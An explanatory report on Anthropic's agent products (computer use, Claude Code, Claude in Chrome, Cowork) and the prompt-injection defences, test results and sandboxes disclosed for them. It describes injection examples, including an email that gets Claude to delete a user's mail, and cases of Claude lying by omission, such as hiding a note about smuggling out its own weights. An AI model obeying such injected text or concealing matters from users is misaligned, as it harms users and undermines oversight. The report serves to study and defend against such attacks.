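# Anthropic's computer use and agent product announcements, and what they disclose about safety

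## How Claude operates a computer, and the safety argument of October 2024

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It called this skill computer use. Over the next two years it also brought Claude into programmers' terminals, the Chrome browser and users' own desktops. In the posts announcing these products, Anthropic names risks, describes defences, sometimes reports test results, and tells users what not to give Claude access to.

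### Agents and prompt injection

All of these products are agents, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines as AI models that decide for themselves how to carry out a task and which tools to use, instead of following a fixed script. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, if a user asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip, Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

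Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the intelligence. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can call on, such as email or the expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. Safety can fail at any of these points. Even a well-trained model can be attacked through a carelessly written harness, a tool that permits too much or an exposed environment. When Anthropic announced computer use in October 2024, it supplied the model and left the environment to developers.

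An agent that reads other people's content is exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox finds an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. Access to more content gives attackers more places to hide such instructions, and access to more tools increases the damage a successful attack can do.

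### The computer-use loop

In the first version, developers had to provide the computer themselves. Anthropic did not host one for the model to use, as Simon Willison (2024) pointed out on launch day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. The developer's program sends Claude the user's request and screenshots, Claude sends back commands, and the program carries them out.

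Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." Claude first asks for a screenshot. The developer's program captures the screen and returns the image. The screen should belong to a virtual machine or container, an isolated computing environment that exists only in software. Claude finds the browser icon in the image and replies with a command, such as a left click at specific coordinates. The program moves the mouse, clicks, and returns the result, and Claude asks for a new screenshot to see what changed. The cycle ends when Claude replies with text and no further command, or when it reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds.

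The hard part is turning a screenshot into coordinates. According to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's research post accompanying the launch, Claude counts how many pixels across and down the cursor must move to reach its target. Anthropic called accurate counting critical and compared the difficulty to language models' trouble counting the A's in "banana". Willison thought this ability was the most important new feature, because earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot.

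Claude receives still images rather than video, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them. Anthropic has since sped up the loop by letting Claude send actions in batches. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, describes how Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request together, which the program runs in order, stopping at the first failure. Batching makes supervision harder because one batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. A developer who wants a person to confirm consequential actions therefore has to put the check before each command in the batch.

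### Training and test scores

Anthropic taught Claude computer use with a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during that training. The training therefore included no live web pages, where a deployed agent would later encounter injected instructions. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude generalised from so few programs. It could turn a written request into a sequence of steps, and it retried when it met an obstacle.

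Anthropic measured the result with a public benchmark. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with ordinary software such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the mail program Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP. Each task starts from a prepared state, with work already under way, and ends with a script that checks the outcome, such as whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the browser or what a table contains. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model tested completed 12.24%.

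Claude scored 14.9% in the screenshot-only category, with a limit of 15 steps per task. The research post gives 7.7% for the next-best model and 70-75% as the usual human level, while Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives 7.8% for the next-best model. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical supplement on the new models, reports that Claude scored 22% with a better prompt and 50 steps. At 15 steps, Claude completed 54.2% of the tasks in the operating system itself, but only 7.7% of those in office software and 7.9% of the workflows that ran across several applications.

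Anthropic openly acknowledged that computer use was slow and often made mistakes, and that Claude could not yet drag or zoom. While staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic presented both as amusing errors, but the lost recording is also a small example of an agent destroying a user's work with no attacker involved.

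Claude's scores on short desktop tasks have since passed the human figure. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark, according to figures R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's safety documentation. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's results sheet, lists the same model at 86.0% in a run on August 1, 2026. These are the closest comparisons with Claude's 14.9% in October 2024.

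Agents do worse on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. Agents earn partial credit for each checkpoint they pass (about 27 per task) and complete a workflow only if they pass all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the workflows. Its successors do better. Vellum, a software company, reproduced Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised set of the tasks, which were 77.9% for partial credit and 41.7% for full completion.

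The latest score is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 89.3% on the offline portion of OSWorld 2.1. That score includes partial credit, and the page lists no figure for full completion, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 14.9% to measure improvement.

The errors have also changed. The agents that *OSWorld 2.0* tested in June 2026 handled buttons and menus well, but they failed by dropping constraints the user had stated, missing messages that arrived mid-task, and guessing when they should have asked. An agent that guesses is less safe than its score suggests, because much of the advice on supervising agents relies on a person having the chance to answer the agent's questions.

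### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic called computer use experimental and error-prone, but released it partly to get feedback from developers. Its research post also gives a safety argument for the release.

Anthropic argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has and does little to increase those skills, so the harms to worry about are present-day ones, such as spam and fraud, rather than catastrophes. The company checked this against its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The new Claude stayed at AI Safety Level 2, which meant that Anthropic had found no indicators of catastrophic risk and considered its existing safeguards sufficient. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that do present such risks. Because future models might well need those higher levels, Anthropic concluded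 that it was better to introduce computer use now and start on its problems "before the stakes are too high" than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

The claim about barriers was reasonable for a model that failed at 85% of short desktop tasks. The Anthropic addendum considered the risk that computer use could let novices run hacking scripts by pointing and clicking, but argued that people who need that much help probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. That argument covers only novices. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in an espionage campaign. Claude Code can act through code and files without clicking on a screen, so the case does not refute the claim about computer use in particular. But espionage is unlikely to be the work of novices, and a lower barrier evidently helps skilled people too.

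The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested the model before release, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed it separately. Anthropic's own tests found stronger capabilities in every risk area, but none that called for safety Level 3. That judgement covered only this model. The accompanying forecast that later models would be more dangerous soon came true. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. The product page for Fable 5.2 says people could misuse the model's abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, so Anthropic sells it with safeguards that block or limit its help in those fields.

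It is harder to tell whether the early start helped Anthropic prepare as intended, but there is some evidence that it did. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of injection attacks, drawn partly from monitoring real use, that the company uses to train new models. Attacks now succeed far less often than they did. But the library also draws on automated attackers and hired testers, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the public release added. In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic still warns, in almost the same words as on launch day, that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content over those of its user.

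The argument supports only starting while models were weak. The wider releases of 2026 came after the stakes had risen, so they have to be justified by how good the defences were by then.

### What Anthropic disclosed about risk

The research post names prompt injection as a concern and explains that Claude may encounter it in screenshots from computers connected to the internet, but it gives no figure for how often attacks work. The addendum reports that Anthropic built internal test sets of injection attacks and trained the models on adversarial interactions. It gives no results from those tests, although it reports the rate at which the models refuse toxic requests to a tenth of a percent. It also defines prompt injection differently, as something "a malicious user" does to a model, and claims that the models are better at recognising adversarial prompts from a user. With computer use,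 however, the attack comes from whoever wrote the web page, and the user is its victim.

Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that such an attack needed only a web page with instructions for the computer to download a file called "Support Tool" and launch it. Willison noted this in an update to his post.

Protection against injection fell largely to developers, whom the research post told to take "the relevant precautions". Anthropic's documentation lists four, and the addendum of October 2024 has the same ones in brief:

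- Run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, to prevent accidents and direct attacks on the system.
- Keep sensitive data away from it, such as account logins.
- Limit its internet access to a list of approved domains.
- Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, and anything that needs consent, such as accepting cookies, making a payment or agreeing to terms of service.

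The documentation also advises developers to tell their users about the risks and get their consent. These precautions are sound, but each makes the product less useful. The documentation also explains how to give Claude a username and password when a task requires a login, and warns that doing so makes the consequences of a prompt injection worse. Anthropic later added classifiers that scan screenshots for injected instructions and, when they find any, prompt Claude to check with the user. It still recommended the original precautions.

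Anthropic did more of the work itself to prevent users from misusing Claude. Its testers had identified mass account creation, mass distribution of content, evasion of age checks and abusive form-filling as possible abuses, none of them imminent. With the US elections two weeks away, Anthropic began monitoring for requests to engage in election-related activity and set up systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. It judged that computer use was not yet capable or scalable enough to pose more risk than existing tools.

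### Later releases

Anthropic's 2024 precautions were based on Claude using an isolated machine with no passwords on it, but later products let Claude work with the files, logins and screens that people use every day.

- **February 2025: Claude Code.** A coding agent that writes and runs code and manages files for a developer.
- **August 26, 2025: Claude for Chrome.** A browser extension, later renamed Claude in Chrome, that reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms with the user's existing logins. It began as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers, as the headline of PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users* records, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* date its expansion to 10,000 to September 16.
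- **January 2026: Cowork.** A desktop agent for work other than programming. In Anthropic's *Cowork* the user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it.
- **March 23, 2026: desktop control.** With the feature in Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude points and clicks on the user's own screen from Cowork or Claude Code, and can open files, use the browser and run developer tools. It is a fallback for when Claude has no direct connection to an application, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).
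- **August 26, 2026: general availability in Chrome.** Anthropic's blog index gives the day, exactly a year after the pilot began. Every paid plan now includes the extension, and Claude can act on pages and in logged-in accounts without the user's approval for each action, after a classifier has checked it.

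## Prompt injection in the browser: the defences and the test results

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published in August 2025 when the first 1,000 subscribers were given access to the Chrome extension, describes an attack that had worked on Claude. A user asks Claude to go through their inbox, where one message poses as a notice from the user's employer. It tells staff to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and claims that no further confirmation is necessary. Claude deletes the user's emails without checking with the user, explaining that the security team requested it.

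The attacker in this example needs only the victim's email address. The line about confirmation is meant to bypass the one check that would have saved the mail. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude read the same message, called it an apparent phishing attempt and left the inbox unchanged.

### What a browser adds to the risk

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that browsers make prompt injection worse because every page, embedded document, advertisement and script can carry instructions, and because a hijacked browser agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, supposedly from a vendor, contains instructions in white text on a white background for Claude to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside email address before drafting the replies.

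Anthropic's testers hid some instructions in places specific to browsers, where an agent might read them but a person probably would not. They used web addresses, tab titles, and form fields that exist in a page's code but don't appear on the screen.

An agent can also carry information between websites that the browser keeps apart. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, generally stops a page on one site from reading a user's data on another, but an agent that works across both sites can read it. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site, so the policy's protection in those browsers depends on how well the agent resists injection.

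Attackers do not have to choose their victims. Anthropic pointed out in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model) that a single poisoned page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

### Training, probes and red-teaming

When the pilot launched, Anthropic relied mainly on permissions, a list of blocked sites and better standing instructions to the model, and had only begun to build detectors for injected text. By November 2025 it was describing three defences aimed at the injected text.

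One defence is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. Anthropic shows Claude simulated web content containing injected instructions and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to follow them, even when they sound urgent or official.

Another defence is a set of detectors, which Anthropic now calls probes. When Claude opens a page or an email, the probes scan the content returned by the tool call for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. If a probe finds a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The task does not necessarily stop, so much still depends on Claude heeding the warning. A separate classifier now checks Claude's actions before they run.

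The remaining defence is red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Anthropic adds any attack that succeeds against a current model to its attack library, which helps to train the probes and later models. The defences are therefore trained mostly on attacks that somebody has already found.

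Training against prompt injection may have side effects. In simulated tests of early versions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic saw two isolated cases in which the model lied by omission. In one, it misreported fictional search results that were critical of Anthropic's safety efforts. In the other, it failed to mention a fictional note from an earlier copy of the model about how to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's best explanation was that its work against prompt injection had caused both. That is plausible, since a model that has learned to disregard suspicious text might also fail to tell the user about it.

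### The tests of 2025

Anthropic reports its results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wants. For the pilot, Anthropic tried 123 attacks across 29 scenarios in "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked the user for confirmation much less often than it did by default. The new mitigations reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, which was lower than the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use feature.

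Anthropic also tested four types of attack that work only in a browser, such as the invisible form fields, and the mitigations cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. It had developed mitigations with browser-specific attacks in mind, so the result is evidence that it fixed vulnerabilities it knew about, but much weaker evidence that the mitigations would stop attacks it hadn't anticipated.

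In November 2025 Anthropic used a tougher test. A fixed list of attacks can give "a false sense of security", as Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. The new test used an adaptive attacker, a program that changes its approach in response to what has failed. It could try and combine many techniques already known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each web environment. Anthropic ran it against four models, first alone, then with the safeguards from the pilot, then with improved ones:

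| Model | Model alone | With the pilot's safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic used these results to justify opening the extension to everyone on its Max plan. The results also reflect badly on the original pilot. The August safeguards had halved the success rate of the 123 attacks, but they cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by less than a quarter against Sonnet 4 and hardly reduced it against Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards did far better, and made more difference than the choice of model. Anthropic rounded the lowest success rate to 1% in its text and called that a "meaningful risk".

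### What the percentages count

The 1.4% is a share of the attacks that Claude encountered. Anthropic leaves out attacks planted on pages that Claude never opened. If a tester planted 100 attacks, and Claude encountered 40 and obeyed four, Anthropic would report 10%, while counting all the planted attacks would give 4%. Anthropic's method is the right one for comparing models, because otherwise a model that never reached the page containing the attack would look robust. But a user's risk also depends on how often Claude encounters attacks, which these tests do not measure.

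Anthropic had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each attack had worked. It almost never missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success, so the published success rates are probably a little too high.

Real attackers can try again, which is a bigger complication. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 11.2% per attempt, an attacker with ten tries has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.4%, the attacker needs about 50 tries to have a 50% chance.

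Another test of Opus 4.5 shows that the independence assumption is too simple. Gray Swan, a security company, keeps a benchmark of attacks that work on several models, drawn from a public arena where thousands of experts compete to break AI agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attack of this kind succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, close to the reported figure, but 99% with 100. The gap is probably there because scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attack succeeded in half of the scenarios and none succeeded in the other half, the rate would stay at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

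Even when a single attack rarely succeeds, the success rate can rise sharply if the attacker keeps trying. In the system card's coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 0.3% of the time on the first attempt and 10% of the time when allowed 200 attempts, even though the model reasoned at length before acting. When the model controlled a computer through the screen without that extra reasoning, the rate rose from 0.71% to 28.6%, and safeguards reduced the higher rate to 14.3%. With the extra reasoning, no attack worked in this test. The screen-based results for 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that Anthropic used very few scenarios. If so, a different outcome in one scenario would change the result by about seven percentage points.

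The November browser figures are rates per attempt. Anthropic did not publish the share of web environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded. That share is almost certainly higher than 1.4%, and it would be more useful to users for judging the risk from a persistent attacker.

### The harder test of August 2026

By the time the extension became generally available, Anthropic's test from the pilot was no longer useful. Anthropic reported that none of the test's attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers, and retired it. This result is not strictly comparable with the November figures because Anthropic ran the models inside Cowork, let them reason before acting, and replaced the old judge with a stricter grading process that included manual review.

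It then reported results from a new set of stronger attacks supplied by professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, as did 3.8% of those that reached Opus 5. With probes and the classifier that checks actions, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and judged them all low severity.

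This test also included Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025, and 16.7% of the attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacker had succeeded 1.4% of the time against the same model with what seems to be the same protection. Anthropic changed its grading between the two tests, but the new method produces fewer false alarms, so if anything it should have lowered the rate. The twelvefold difference must therefore come mostly from the attacks. In November the probes had seemed to stop more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.5, but they stopped about one in twenty when skilled people were looking for new attacks.

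This makes the results for Opus 5 more impressive, since most of the improvement came from the model itself and held up against the stronger attacks. But it also limits what readers can conclude from the 0%. A user who took 1.4% as the risk from a determined attacker in November 2025 would have underestimated it by a factor of twelve.

Results in other system cards from 2026 vary just as widely. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers failed every time in a coding environment. VentureBeat reported that in screen-based use they succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards). In the same kind of test, attackers had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with its extra reasoning switched on. Opus 4.6 may have been more vulnerable, but Anthropic had also promised to develop stronger attacks after the old ones failed against Opus 4.5.

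A VentureBeat headline gave a 31% hijacking rate for the browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, before safeguards. Anthropic's current user guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives a rate below 0.08% for the same model with safeguards, on an internal test that combines known techniques. The safeguards probably explain part of the gap, but the two rates may measure different things.

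With Opus 5, in July, the success rate of browser attacks fell to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 called the model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. Some requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier blocks them, and the tests accounted for this, so the product's resistance depends partly on Opus 4.8. The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

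### An outside test of Claude Code and Codex

For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that it did not show to Anthropic and ran each ten times, making 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

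None of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. With permission checks switched off, 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Very few attempts succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode, so most of their advantage in this test came from the models themselves.

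There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chrome extensions, so the result doesn't directly measure the safety of Claude in Chrome. OpenAI had also updated its approval mode shortly before Anthropic published. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, their failure would rule out only attack success rates above roughly 0.4%, and ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent.

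The main weakness is that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This was fair in that every model in the comparison faced the attacks for the first time, but a real attacker would have adapted them to the models under test. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) recounts that, within weeks of the announcement, two outside researchers had published attacks on Claude Code with much higher success rates. One reported 60% against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the other 60 to 80%. These rates do not contradict an average of zero over 72 other scenarios, because they describe single attacks that their inventors had refined until they worked, but an attacker needs only one such attack.

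### Was 11.2% good enough?

Simon Willison made a similar point in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), published the day the pilot began. Two days earlier he had predicted that browser extensions of this kind were "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. He gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, and called its approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but he still considered 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode and that by default users had to approve sites and risky actions, but he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks. He found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without 100% reliable protection.

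He was right about 11.2%. An ordinary program that failed on one input in nine might only be annoying, because nobody would be choosing inputs to make it fail. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, drop the attacks that fail and keep the ones that work.

Anthropic's later results are a partial answer. Anthropic kept the pilot small while the rate was that high, and had brought the rate close to zero on harder attacks by the time it offered the extension on every paid plan. In July 2026 Willison (2026) passed on a remark by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". But Anthropic has not met Willison's standard and does not claim to. It still tells users of the extension that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks may emerge which its evaluations did not cover. Outsiders have kept finding new attacks. Constantin (2026)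 reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

The case for wider release depends on what a successful attack can reach, as well as on how often attacks succeed. Many people would tolerate losing the contents of a throwaway account once in a thousand attacks, but that rate is probably too high for a company's email or a bank account.

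Customers also cannot easily compare the percentages between companies. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, it wrote, and "none are independently verified". It suggested that standards bodies such as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, maintain shared benchmarks. Anthropic's reporting is more detailed than that of its competitors. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use, and for repeated attempts in three of them. OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Critics can therefore quote more failures from a company that discloses as much as Anthropic than from one that publishes nothing.

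Some of the shared infrastructure already exists. In March, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large public competition in which people tried to plant instructions in the emails, documents and code that agents read. Gray Swan led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The Trajectory Labs test in July also provided some outside verification, although Anthropic commissioned it and published the results itself.

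## Permissions, sandboxes and warnings: what the agent is kept from reaching

When an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and on whether a person has to approve its next step. Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* in August 2025, the same month as the Chrome pilot. It sets out five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy over long interactions, and secure the agent's dealings with other systems.

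The framework describes a "central tension" between autonomy and oversight. Agents are valuable because they work independently, but people should control how an agent pursues their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions. If an agent that manages expenses notices that a company is overspending on software, the company would probably want to approve any cancellations. Even a harmless request like "organize my files" can go wrong if the agent deletes files it identifies as duplicates and rearranges every folder. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to measure reliably whether an agent's values match its user's. It wrote that transparency and control would be particularly important until it could, which makes human approval partly a substitute for that measurement.

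### Asking first

Claude Code originally let Claude read files in the directory where the user had started the program, but required it to ask before editing files, running most commands or using the network. Users could give standing permission for routine tasks, follow Claude's progress on a to-do list and stop it at any time. Asking for permission remained the default until August 2026, when auto mode replaced it on most plans.

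An agent that can only read may still encounter injected instructions, but it has few ways to carry them out. The approvals were meant to stop harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, explains that this could work because the typical user was a developer, who could read a shell command and judge what it would do.

A long task can require dozens of approvals, and people stop reading the requests. Anthropic therefore added Plan Mode, in which Claude presents its whole plan before starting. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still interrupt while Claude carries it out. Anthropic found that users mostly want to judge the overall strategy. Reviewing the plan can catch a misunderstanding, but it may not reveal a prompt injection, because Claude may write the plan before it opens the web page or email that contains the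 attack.

Anthropic also trains Claude to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous. On complex tasks Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic cites this as a sign that the training has an effect, although the figure doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

In the Chrome pilot, users controlled Claude's access site by site and could revoke it at any time. Claude asked for approval before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions even in the experimental autonomous mode. Anthropic also blocked certain categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It advised testers to start with sites they trusted and to avoid sites involving financial, legal or medical information.

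Confirmations, unlike site blocks, work only if the user reads them. SiliconANGLE (2025) raised this problem the day after the launch, warning that all computer users eventually suffer from "automation bias".

Anthropic has since tightened some browser rules and loosened others. In the pilot, Claude could make a purchase if the user confirmed it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists purchases as prohibited in every mode, along with creating accounts, trading and permanently deleting files or emails. In manual mode, users approve a plan that names the websites Claude will visit, and Claude must ask before visiting any others.

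The guide is inconsistent about the loosest setting, "Skip all approvals". It says that Claude does not pause to ask in this mode, but also that Claude always needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information. The guide's list of prohibited actions includes following instructions from emails or web content, which is the behaviour that prompt injection relies on. Software can block a web address, but this prohibition works only if something recognises the attack.

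### The sandbox

On October 20, 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system enforces the sandbox's boundary, and Claude can work inside it without asking for approval at each step.

The sandbox's filesystem isolation lets Claude change files only in its working directory. Its network isolation sends all internet traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Both restrictions also cover any script or program that Claude's commands start, so Claude can't avoid them by writing a script.

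Network isolation and filesystem isolation each fail without the other. If Claude could connect to any server, an attacker could make it send out the user's SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. If Claude could change any file, it could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network.

Anthropic launched a cloud version of Claude Code at the same time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, it copies the developer's code to a virtual machine managed by Anthropic, where Claude edits and tests it. The developer's real credentials for GitHub, the code-hosting service, never enter that machine. Claude gets a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy attaches the real credential only after checking each request, for instance that Claude is sending its changes to the agreed branch of the project. Someone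 who took over the session could misuse the access Claude had been given, but could not steal the developer's GitHub credentials.

Willison, who had early access, compared the cloud version to running Claude Code with permission checks off inside Anthropic's container. Anthropic requires fewer approvals there because Claude can do less damage.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

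Anthropic wrote that with sandboxing, even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and cannot affect the user's overall security. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, outside researchers and Anthropic itself later found that data could still leave its agents' environments through permitted routes, and Anthropic changed the design.

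The original claim was also too strong for other reasons. A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and in Claude Code the user can approve exceptions. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can still let a command run without them. By May 2026 Anthropic was describing containment more modestly, as a way to limit the damage from a failure. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, welcomed the detail in that account. He had often complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

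### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork brought the technology behind Claude Code to people who don't program. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Claude Code's name and coding interface had put many of them off. Anthropic's engineers decided that an office worker should not have to judge shell commands, so they gave Cowork a stronger boundary that did not depend on the user's expertise.

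The first version of Cowork ran in a full virtual machine, with its own operating system and files. Claude could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of its own settings. Login details stayed in the computer's password store. In its announcement of January 12, 2026, Anthropic promised that Claude could not read or edit anything without explicit access, but did not explain how it enforced this. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the same day mention an isolated virtual machine. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, identified the technology by having Claude Code reverse-engineer the app.

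The virtual machine protected the rest of the computer, but not the chosen folder. Anthropic said that Claude would ask before any significant action, but warned that it could delete local files if instructed to and might misunderstand its instructions. Cowork now requires explicit permission before Claude permanently deletes a file. It can also limit Claude to reading a folder's contents, or let it read and write but not delete.

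Anthropic later weakened the separation to make Cowork more reliable. Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop, which handles the conversation and calls tools, onto the user's computer. Only the code that Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine. Anthropic said the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confined that code.

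That is true of the code, but the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, subject to permission checks in the application, according to Anthropic's overview of the desktop architecture. For those actions, users depend on Anthropic's own software for protection instead of the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers recommend caution about custom components because the standard isolation tools had held up, while flaws appeared in what Anthropic built around them.

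Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

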